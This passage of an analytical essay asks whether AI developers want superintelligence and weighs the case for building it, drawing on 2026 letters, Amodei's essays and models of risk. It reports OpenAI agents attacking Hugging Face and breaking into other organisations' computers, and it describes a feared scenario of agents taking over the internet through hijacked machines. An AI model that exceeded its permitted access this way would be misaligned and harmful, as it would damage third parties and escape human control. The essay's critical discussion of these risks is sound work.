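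But many developers already know that AI could be catastrophic. Hubinger supported Coxon's statement, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and did not announce that he was leaving. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for investors warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies have legal reasons to list every serious risk in a prospectus, so the warning is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders feel, but they almost certainly know about the risk.

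These people are more like a buyer who has heard that the cottage might flood and plans to use sandbags. They understand the danger but think it less likely than Yudkowsky and Soares do. Almost nobody would knowingly build a machine with a 95% chance of killing everyone, but some people will accept a 10% chance if they expect enormous benefits or think a less careful rival will otherwise build it first. Whether developers want something they would reject if they understood it therefore depends mostly on how dangerous superintelligence is, which research into their motives cannot settle.

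Amodei comes close to accepting the conditional form of the claim. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". If he means this and is wrong about safety, Anthropic is building something its chief executive would not want if he knew the facts.

Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, might want superintelligence even if it fits the unattractive description. Several accounts say that he regards superintelligent AI as the next step in evolution and has dismissed efforts to protect humanity from it as "speciesist", though he has not confirmed this publicly.

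### What each claim predicts

To test these ideas against the companies' conduct, it helps to say in advance what each would lead us to expect.

| Claim | What we should see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Disbelief | Money and the best researchers move from training stronger models to ordinary products | Rising spending on stronger models, and private fear of them |
| Money or power | Support for rules that hurt rivals, and opposition to rules that hurt the company itself | Accepting a costly rule that brings the company no advantage |
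| A limited tool | A stated level of ability at which the company will stop | Work on systems meant to go beyond any such level |
| Misunderstanding | People stop or leave once they accept that the danger is great | People accept that the danger is great and carry on |

The main evidence from the companies' conduct in 2026 is a letter from their employees, Amodei's proposals for slower development, and the companies' continued spending.

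### The pacing letter

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter, asks for tools to control the pace of AI development, but not for a slowdown. It argues that society may need "the option to buy time", and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces a count of signatures by company from shortly after publication. The employee numbers come from LinkedIn, so the percentages are approximate.

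| Company | Signatures | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Most employees did not sign the letter, but senior people were much more likely to. Amodei and several other Anthropic founders signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, and both companies endorsed it. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI was missing. The programmer Simon Willison later found 1,324 signatures, including Sutskever's.

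The letter is evidence that its signatories do not think progress has stalled, since they would then have little reason to fear that AI might soon improve too quickly to control. The 267 people who had signed anonymously by the end of the first day are especially hard to dismiss as publicity seekers, because nobody outside the project knows who they are. One OpenAI signatory, Geoff Penington, wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find and now half wished they were harder. Someone in his job would be unlikely to say this unless he thought the improvements were real.

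The text is much weaker evidence of whether its signatories want superintelligence, because people with opposite wishes signed it. An OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy opposes stopping AI development and looks forward to sharing the galaxy with "a pantheon of artificial superintelligences". A colleague, Micah Carroll, thought people might urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Both could reasonably ask for tools to control the pace of development.

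Fortune (2026) described the wording as careful and slightly vague, and suggested that the regulatory climate might be the reason. Soares was more critical, pointing out that the "emerging risks" in the letter could mean today's models breaking into other companies' computers or future machines replacing humanity, and that readers might think of the first while many signatories had the second in mind. Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but defended it, because a blunter letter would have attracted fewer signatures. Soares and Mowshowitz are probably both right, and the ambiguity that attracted more signatures also means we learn less from each one.

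Signing the letter also did not commit the companies to anything, so a company that cared only about its reputation could have endorsed it just as easily.

### Amodei's proposals

Amodei's two essays go further than the letter. In the September essay, he wrote that developers must improve AI more slowly because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree to limit the rate of progress, and that the United States seek an agreement with China. Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately.

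The November essay outlines legislation, including "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". This is the strongest recent evidence that Amodei wants to stop short of superintelligence in the strong sense, since a self-improving system is the most commonly proposed way of reaching it. But a speed limit does not restrict how far anyone may go. At half speed, AI would take four years to reach a level it would otherwise reach in two. Amodei also says that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, and that slowing down does not mean halting technical progress. Someone who very much wanted superintelligence, but wanted it to be safe, could support all of these proposals.

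Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, accepts in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei believes what he writes, but argues that Amodei's concern comes second to his commercial ambitions and that all his proposals benefit Anthropic. Anthropic already does much of the testing that Amodei wants the government to require of everyone, so its rivals would have more to change.

Karpf also doubts that outside evaluators would restrain anyone. He has seen junior jobs at Anthropic advertised at around $400,000. An evaluator who earned a fifth of that for similar work at the next desk would soon apply for a job there, he argues, and one on a matching salary would probably depend on money from the same funders. He compares such evaluators to the accountants at Arthur Andersen who audited the energy company Enron before its collapse. He says supervisors inside banks are different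 because the government requires them and can impose large fines.

This is a serious objection to the evaluators, but it is weaker evidence about what Amodei wants. A rule can help Anthropic and also make AI safer, and we should expect people to notice the safety benefit more easily when the rule also helps the company. Amodei replies in the November essay that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much it gave up, or whether it gained a better reputation in return.

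Karpf tests Amodei's sincerity by asking whether he was worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Less than two weeks later, Altman delayed OpenAI's share sale, saying that the company would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions". By this test Altman is more worried than Amodei, yet Karpf thinks that, of the two, only Amodei believes what he says. So the timing of a share sale is a poor guide to anyone's beliefs. Basu reports that OpenAI was also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, so the delay need not have slowed its research.

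### Continued spending

Critics often treat the companies' spending as proof that their calls for caution are insincere. If they really feared these systems, the argument goes, they would stop building them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives the standard reply in its headline. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. Imagine two companies that rate the possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best):

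| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company slows down** | 3 | 1 |
| **Company races** | 4 | 2 |

Racing is better for each company whether its rival slows down (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 1). Both companies therefore race and get 2, although each would prefer the 3 it would get if both slowed down.

Now suppose the companies prefer racing, and rate racing together at 3 and slowing down together at 2. They would behave the same way as companies that prefer slowing down together. Their spending therefore shows only what they prefer to do while their rivals are free to race, not what they would choose for everyone. The two kinds of company would act differently only if someone offered them an agreement that also bound their rivals.

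Nobody has made such an offer. The six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 promised controls and outside audits, but TechSpot found no penalties for breaking the promise. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has ruled out a pause, saying China would not join one.

How companies respond to smaller compulsory rules is the closest thing to a test of this claim. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, accuses technology companies of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cites OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. This looks bad for OpenAI, because a company trapped in a prisoner's dilemma should want a rule that applies to every company. But it isn't conclusive, since a company might oppose a particular state's bill and still support a national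 or international rule.

The dilemma is also only a partial excuse. It explains why a company keeps training stronger models, but not why it would neglect precautions that take little effort. According to a New York Times report that Basu cites, OpenAI executives dismissed safety warnings from inside the company months before its models started breaking into other organisations' computers. If that is accurate, competition may have made the executives hurry, but it did not make them ignore their own staff. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its frontier model development, which suggests that it could slow down a little when it chose to.

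### Evidence that fits everything

The table compares this conduct with the four claims. "Fits" means only that someone who accepts the claim should not be surprised.

| Conduct in 2026 | Disbelief | Money or power | A limited tool | Misunderstanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launching consumer products, such as OpenAI's personal assistant | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Using the word "superintelligence" | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
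| Raising billions for stronger models | Awkward | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Employees warning that they may lose control | Awkward | Awkward for anonymous signatories | Fits | Fits |
| Proposing speed limits but no final level | Awkward | Fits | Fits in part | Fits |
| Lobbying against compulsory audits | Fits | Fits | Awkward | Fits |
| Staying at a company despite expecting a serious risk of extinction | Awkward | Fits | Fits | Awkward |

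Sceptics most often mention developers' products and vocabulary, but these fit all four claims and so don't favour any of them. All seven kinds of conduct also fit the simplest view, that developers want superintelligence and want to survive it. Developers who wanted both would still need revenue, worry about control, prefer their own rules to a legislature's and keep up with their rivals.

The explanation that developers do not believe in superintelligence has the least support, at least for OpenAI and Anthropic. A desire for money or power fits almost all the evidence, partly because it is so broad, but it is also compatible with wanting superintelligence. The explanation that developers want only a limited tool has some support in Amodei's case. It would have much more if Anthropic named a level of ability that it would not exceed even if it thought the next system was safe, but none of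 the statements or proposals described here includes such a limit.

Whether the claim is true also depends on which developers it refers to. Coxon and Hubinger worked at the same company and publicly agreed about the danger, but one resigned and the other stayed. Hatfield-Dodds reportedly thinks that nobody should build anything massively superhuman, while an OpenAI employee who signed the same letter as Amodei hopes for many superintelligences. The companies employ thousands of people, and the few who decide what to build may not want what their colleagues want.

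## How the case for building it depends on what is meant

The case for building superintelligence depends on what the system would do, which differs between the strong and the limited sense of the term. A developer's motive, whether greed or kindness, doesn't determine whether they are right to build it.

### The usual justification

Developers tend to give their reasons piecemeal, in essays and interviews. Put together, the reasons form an argument with five premises, and each has at least a rough statement from a developer:

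1. *It would bring great benefits.* Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases, greatly speed up economic growth and bring about "a renaissance of democracy and freedom". Sam Altman went further in 2024. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* quotes his hopes of fixing the climate, establishing a space colony and discovering all of physics.
2. *It can arrive in time.* In January 2026 Amodei thought that powerful AI could be two years away, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, recalls realising in mid-2023 that he would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than himself.
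3. *Developers can keep the risks acceptable.* Amodei accepts that nobody can reduce the risks to zero, but says that with the right choices "we can make them very small".
4. *Nothing lesser would do.* Pachocki comes closest to saying this. Mowshowitz (2026), in the commentary *An Alien Mind: Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, summarises Pachocki's view as being that the main argument left for scaling AI is defence against other people's scaled AI.
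5. *If careful developers hold back, others will not.* Amodei writes that not building AI might simply put it "in the hands of authoritarian powers".

These statements do not all describe the same system. Amodei is mostly writing about powerful AI, which is close to superintelligence in the limited sense. Altman's list sounds more like the strong sense, and Pachocki expects AI that increasingly drives its own development. Someone could agree with all of them and still have no argument for building any particular system.

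Pachocki's point about defence also doesn't establish that only superintelligence would be enough. A defender needs AI about as good as the attacker's. If everyone stopped at today's level, today's AI would be good enough for defence, so the argument works only if others keep developing more capable AI. It doesn't show that curing diseases requires superintelligence either. Pachocki writes that AI can be very useful, or very dangerous, without exceeding people at everything, because "it just needs to surpass enough of them".

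### How the premises fare in each sense

| Premise | Limited sense | Strong sense |
|---|---|---|
| Great benefits | Easier to defend, since people know what experts can do | Perhaps far greater, but only if the returns to intelligence stay high |
| In time | Easier, since it is closer to existing systems | Harder, since it needs further steps that nobody can describe yet |
| Acceptable risk | Easier, though still difficult | Harder, since people might not understand what the system was doing |
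| Nothing lesser would do | Harder, since human experts with good tools might do much the same, more slowly | Easier, for goals that no group of experts could reach |
| Others will not hold back | Easier, since a rival could use the system for its own ends | Harder if nobody could control the system, since a rival would gain nothing from it |

The limited sense makes most of the premises easier to defend, but the claim that nothing less would be enough is hard to defend. The million experts might find a cure in one year that human researchers with good software would find in five. Those four years matter a great deal to a patient, but finding the cure sooner doesn't show that superintelligence is necessary to find it.

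The case for building superintelligence in the strong sense has the opposite problem. It is easy to believe that reversing ageing or settling other solar systems would require such a system, but much harder to argue that it would arrive soon and be safe.

A strong system that arrives later than a limited one might still deliver a benefit sooner, because it works faster. If a limited system could develop a drug in a year and a strong one in five weeks, the strong system would finish first if it arrived up to about eleven months later. If it arrived several years later, the limited system would already have developed the drug.

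### Changing the meaning midway

Since each sense has weak premises, it is tempting to defend some premises in one sense and the rest in the other. Some invented figures show how much difference this can make. Suppose the value of building a system is its benefit minus the probability of catastrophe times a loss of 500:

$$V = B - 500r$$

| What is being valued | Benefit (*B*) | Risk (*r*) | Value (*V*) |
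|---|---|---|---|
| Limited sense | 10 | 1% | 5 |
| Strong sense | 100 | 20% | 0 |
| Strong benefits with limited risk | 100 | 1% | 95 |
| Limited benefits with strong risk | 10 | 20% | −90 |

The limited system is modestly worth building, but the strong one is not. The figure of 95 combines the benefits of one system with the risk of the other, so it describes neither and makes a marginal decision look obvious.

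The mistake is easy to make because each claim can be true on its own. A reader may combine Altman's hopes for physics with Amodei's assurance about risk, although the two men were describing different systems. The US government adds to the confusion by using "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI. An official can now truthfully say that super intelligence already helps doctors read scans, but this isn't evidence about an AI that surpasses every doctor.

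Opponents can make the reverse mistake by assuming that the million experts would be as hard to control as a mind far beyond all of them. They then weigh the modest benefit of the experts against the risk of the more capable mind, which gives −90.

However, the two systems may not stay separate. The limited one could help people build the strong one, and if the strong one is more dangerous than the table assumes, this matters a lot. At a risk of 50%, its value is 100 − 250 = −150. If building the limited system then has a one in ten chance of leading to the strong one, its expected value falls from 5 to

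$$0.9 \times 5 + 0.1 \times (-150) = -10.5$$

With these figures, the limited system is a bad bet if the chance that someone goes further is above about 3%. A developer who defends building the limited system therefore also has to explain what would stop anyone from going further.

### Too late or too limited

*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* challenges the premises about both benefits and timing. It argues against accepting known harms now, such as data centres' energy use, in the hope that superintelligence will repair the climate later. It refers to Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who wanted to commit fully to data centres because he thought the world would never meet its climate goals anyway.

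The draft presents a dilemma. An AI with the greatest possible ability on every dimension of intelligence might be able to solve any solvable problem. But nobody knows how to build one, and it would need so much computing power and time that its answers could come too late to help with climate change. To be useful on human timescales, a system would have to be more limited and able to dismiss irrelevant information quickly, but its designers might accidentally remove an ability that the problem requires.

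The argument about a maximal system is weaker than it looks, because even the strong sense of superintelligence doesn't require the greatest possible intelligence. A chess program can beat the world champion without examining every possible game. There is a huge range between a maximal system and one slightly better than people, and the draft gives no reason to think that every system in that range would be too slow or too weak.

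The draft argues more persuasively that problems such as climate change are hard because many people and governments who usually follow their own short-term interests would have to behave differently. A solution would have to work, be morally acceptable to everyone, and fit the time and money available. There may be no such solution for a superintelligence to find.

The draft also questions whether current methods will produce the necessary abilities, on the grounds that there is no good reason to assume fluency in language can turn into scientific creativity. Its references stop in 2024, and the results of 2026 count heavily against this doubt. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found it with the company's AI, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported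 in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its library of mathematics, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent checks.

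Mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis for more than 160 years, so it is now hard to argue that language models cannot do the most creative kind of work, at least in mathematics. But the proof also weakens the premise that nothing less than superintelligence would be enough. Claude needed human guidance for much of the proof, and it would not clearly count as a superintelligence under most published definitions. If a system like that can settle the most famous problem in mathematics, people may not need to build anything far more intelligent to get very large benefits.

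How far this extends beyond mathematics is uncertain. A proof does not require testing on patients or negotiating treaties, and many mathematicians were already working on the assumption that the hypothesis was true. The result is not evidence that Claude, or any more intelligent system, could persuade governments to cut emissions.

Developers also choose which benefits to pursue. Pachocki writes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research but has not prioritized this because it considers recursive self-improvement and automated safety research more urgent. Mowshowitz would prefer AI that is worse at improving itself and better at mathematics or, ideally, medicine.

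### Giving instructions to a far superior mind

Even an obedient superintelligence might be hard to use. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, sets aside whether a superintelligent AI would follow instructions and asks whether people could give it sensible ones. It would probably have options that no human had ever thought of. Nobody can give an example of such an option, so Conitzer imagines that ants have somehow made humans serve them, and writes short memoirs for the humans:

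- Some humans do only the jobs that ants understand, such as building bridges and killing anteaters. They never study disease, so they can't help when an epidemic destroys the colonies.
- Others get their satisfaction from killing anteaters. They breed anteaters on enormous farms, release them next to the colonies and then spear them.
- Others may only give advice. They can tell the ants where food is, but they have no way to explain infection.
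- Others may take only actions that ants would recognise. They can lead a sick ant away from the colony, but they can't develop an antifungal drug.
- Others try to work out what the ants would want if they understood modern physics. They set up a council to decide, and its members disagree.

Conitzer finds none of these arrangements completely satisfactory, because the rules that keep the humans from doing something terrible also prevent most of the help they could give. Using the invented figures, controls that reduced the strong system's risk from 20% to 1% might also reduce its benefit from 100 to 10. Its value would then be 5, the same as the limited system's, though it would have been much harder to develop.

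The analogy probably exaggerates the problem for medicine. Ants have no concept of disease, but people can ask for a cancer drug that leaves the patient alive and well, and can judge the result without understanding the chemistry. The problem is more troubling when the request is vague, such as "make society better", or when the best method has side effects that nobody thought to rule out.

Most of the difficulty disappears if superintelligence is meant in the limited sense. Conitzer describes an AI that understands every subject about as well as a very talented person could understand one after a lifetime of study. People could still contribute usefully to its decisions, given enough effort and help, although a million copies of it would produce far more work than people could check. Conitzer doubts that AI would stop at this level, because humans appeared so recently that they are unlikely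 to be near the limit of possible intelligence.

### Tools instead

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, thinks that people can have almost everything they want without building superintelligence in either sense. His essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) argues for closing the "gates" to both AGI and superintelligence. Its chapter *What are AGI and superintelligence?* sets a high threshold for AGI, defining full AGI as a system that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of the top experts. The million experts would more or less qualify, so Aguirre's proposal would rule them out too.

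*Keep the Future Human* describes the alternative in "Engineering the future". Aguirre sees the main danger in systems that are at once highly autonomous, general and capable. A "tool" lacks at least one of these properties. AlphaGo, for example, is superhuman but can only play Go. Developers could also combine several components into a more powerful system, as long as people could monitor how the parts worked together. If a tool acts by itself, its developers should be able to estimate the probability that it will exceed its limits and justify that estimate, as engineers do in other safety-critical fields. Aguirre hopes that developers will eventually be able to prove mathematically that a person can always switch a system off.

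On this view, scientists don't need a million digital geniuses, because millions of human ones could do far more with better tools. Aguirre admits that cures would take longer and calls this "a real cost". But he argues that if people wait, they can still build superintelligence later, and almost everyone will live to enjoy it, whereas a catastrophe from rushing would be permanent.

AlphaFold supports this proposal, since it has saved biologists a great deal of work without having goals or general abilities. The Riemann proof fits it less well, because Claude is general, can work for long periods without help and evidently has extraordinary mathematical ability, which comes close to the combination that Aguirre wants to avoid. The proof suggests that people can get large benefits without superintelligence, but not that they can get them from tools as restricted as AlphaGo.

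Stopping short of superintelligence also doesn't guarantee safety, as OpenAI agents showed when they attacked Hugging Face. Aguirre says only that tools are "probably, in principle" manageable, and expects them to displace many workers and make manipulation and fraud easier.

### Lives lost to delay

"Almost everyone" excludes the people who die during the wait. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) estimates that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8% of the world's population. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who will eventually die without a dangerous operation but could die at once from having it.

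Bostrom's simplest calculation assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise this to about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it increases life expectancy when

$$(1 - x) \times 1400 > 40$$

which is true for any risk below about 97%. This is not a recommendation to accept such a risk. The calculation ignores how unevenly people would share the gains and losses, and Bostrom goes on to more realistic models. In most of these the best choice is to launch at once or wait a few years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow.

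Bostrom declines to define superintelligence precisely, saying his argument doesn't depend on where the line is. But his numbers depend heavily on what the system can do. If it added 20 years to people's lives instead of 1,360, the same formula would lower the highest acceptable risk from 97% to 33%. A 1,400-year life expectancy may require superintelligence in the strong sense, so anyone who uses the 97% figure to defend a limited system is assuming benefits that system may not provide.

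The case for waiting also depends on how dangerous the system is. A simple estimate counts only the 0.8% of people who die each year and assumes that each of them misses the full 1,400 years. If the risk of launching now is 20%, waiting a year saves more life than it loses as long as the risk falls below about 19.4%. If the risk is already 1%, it would have to fall below about 0.25%, a reduction of three quarters in one year. A developer who thinks the risk is 1% and a critic who thinks it is 20% can therefore disagree about whether to wait, even if they use the same arithmetic and care equally about the dying.

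Two of Bostrom's assumptions make delay look especially harmful. His simplest model compares superintelligence with doing without it, but if Aguirre's tools could deliver the same cures five years later, the loss from forgoing it would be the deaths in those five years. Bostrom also counts only people who are already alive. He leaves future generations for later work, but notes that he concluded in a 2003 paper that when everyone who might ever live is counted, even very long delays can be best if they make extinction less likely.

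In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds things to admire in Bostrom but calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. They may disagree less than this suggests, since Bostrom favours moving quickly to AGI and then, in many cases, pausing briefly before fully deploying it.

### If careful developers hold back

Even if the premise about competition is true, it may not justify joining the race. Suppose a careless developer's system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careful developer's has a 10% chance. If the careful developer joins and the two are equally likely to finish first, the overall risk falls from 20% to 15%. But if competition makes both of them hurry, and the risk rises to 14% for the careful developer and 28% for the careless one, the overall risk is 21%, slightly higher than if the careful developer had stayed out.

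Amodei argues that a careful company can lead others to become more careful, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says that the other companies almost always become more interested in those practices. He also concedes that being ahead accelerates the whole field. Whether Anthropic has reduced the overall risk depends on which effect is larger, and no outsider can measure either very well.

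The evidence is mixed on whether others would hold back. After Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, the leaders of some of the largest rival companies supported him, as Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. But a Chinese commentary on Pachocki's essay, Huxiu's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026), argues that China should keep its own pace, because a country that slows down while it is behind will never catch up. It also calls Pachocki inconsistent for arguing both that OpenAI needs to stay ahead and that everyone should slow down, and predicts that only the first will happen. This is one article and not Chinese policy, but it shows how a call for restraint can look to a competitor. President Trump has also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

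The competition argument is most convincing for superintelligence in the limited sense. An authoritarian government that controlled the million experts could use them for surveillance, propaganda and weapons design, and democracies would have good reason to want their own. For superintelligence in the strong sense, the argument depends much more on whether anyone could control the system. Aguirre describes a race between the United States and China as one that decides "which nation superintelligence gets first", and if he is right, the winner would be no better off than the loser.

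In *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, from If Anyone Builds It, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue instead that a company that feels forced to race should be begging world leaders to end the race. Amodei now asks for international coordination but still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project says he would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead. He accepts the competition argument only as a last resort. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing.

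Some of the disagreement between Lifland and Amodei may come from what each means by "superintelligence". Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Lifland doubts that a year or two would be enough to learn how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence. Both could be right if Amodei means AI comparable to a country of geniuses and Lifland means AI well beyond that.

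Anthropic's first step is a much shorter wait than either of them thinks necessary. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it in research to make later models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations of models led to superintelligence, the waits would total 84 days. Amodei calls the measure an experiment and a "first small step", so it is fairer to judge it as a test of whether a company can keep such a promise than as a plan for making superintelligence safe.

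### Disagreement as a reason to wait

Disagreement about the word alone is a poor reason to stop trying to build superintelligence, though it may seem reckless to continue while developers and their critics describe it in incompatible ways. Doctors treat patients without agreeing on a definition of health, and a company can describe what its next model will do without deciding whether to call it superintelligent.

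Disagreement about the danger is a better reason to delay, if waiting would help resolve it and the answer could change the decision. If the strong system's risk in the invented example is equally likely to be 2% or 38%, the average is still 20%, so building it immediately is worth 0. If research revealed the true risk first, the developers would build the system at 2%, for a value of 90, and refuse at 38%, for a value of 0. The average value is then 45, so they should wait if the delay reduces this value by less than 45.

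Now suppose that the limited system's risk is either 0.5% or 1.5%. Its value is then 7.5 or 2.5, so the developers would build it in either case and would gain nothing by waiting to find out which risk is correct. Waiting could help if the disagreement were wider, because the limited system stops being worthwhile once its risk exceeds 2%. But in general, developers gain more from waiting when the possible outcomes are more extreme, as they are with superintelligence in the strong sense.

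What developers can study in the meantime partly determines whether waiting would resolve the disagreement. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because studying the AI of that time to prevent later dangers was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models because they are similar enough to the dangerous ones. Conitzer is less hopeful about AI that is to people as people are to ants. Aligning it well may require answers to some of the hardest questions in philosophy, such as whether there are moral facts for it to discover, which experiments on current models are unlikely to settle.

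A developer who waited for everyone to agree might therefore wait forever, since a single expert could block the project by continuing to disagree. It would be more practical to specify in advance what evidence would be enough to proceed. For example, a company could commit not to let a model design its successor until outside evaluators had correctly predicted how several earlier models would behave in situations new to those models. Supporters and opponents of superintelligence could both check whether the company had kept that commitment.
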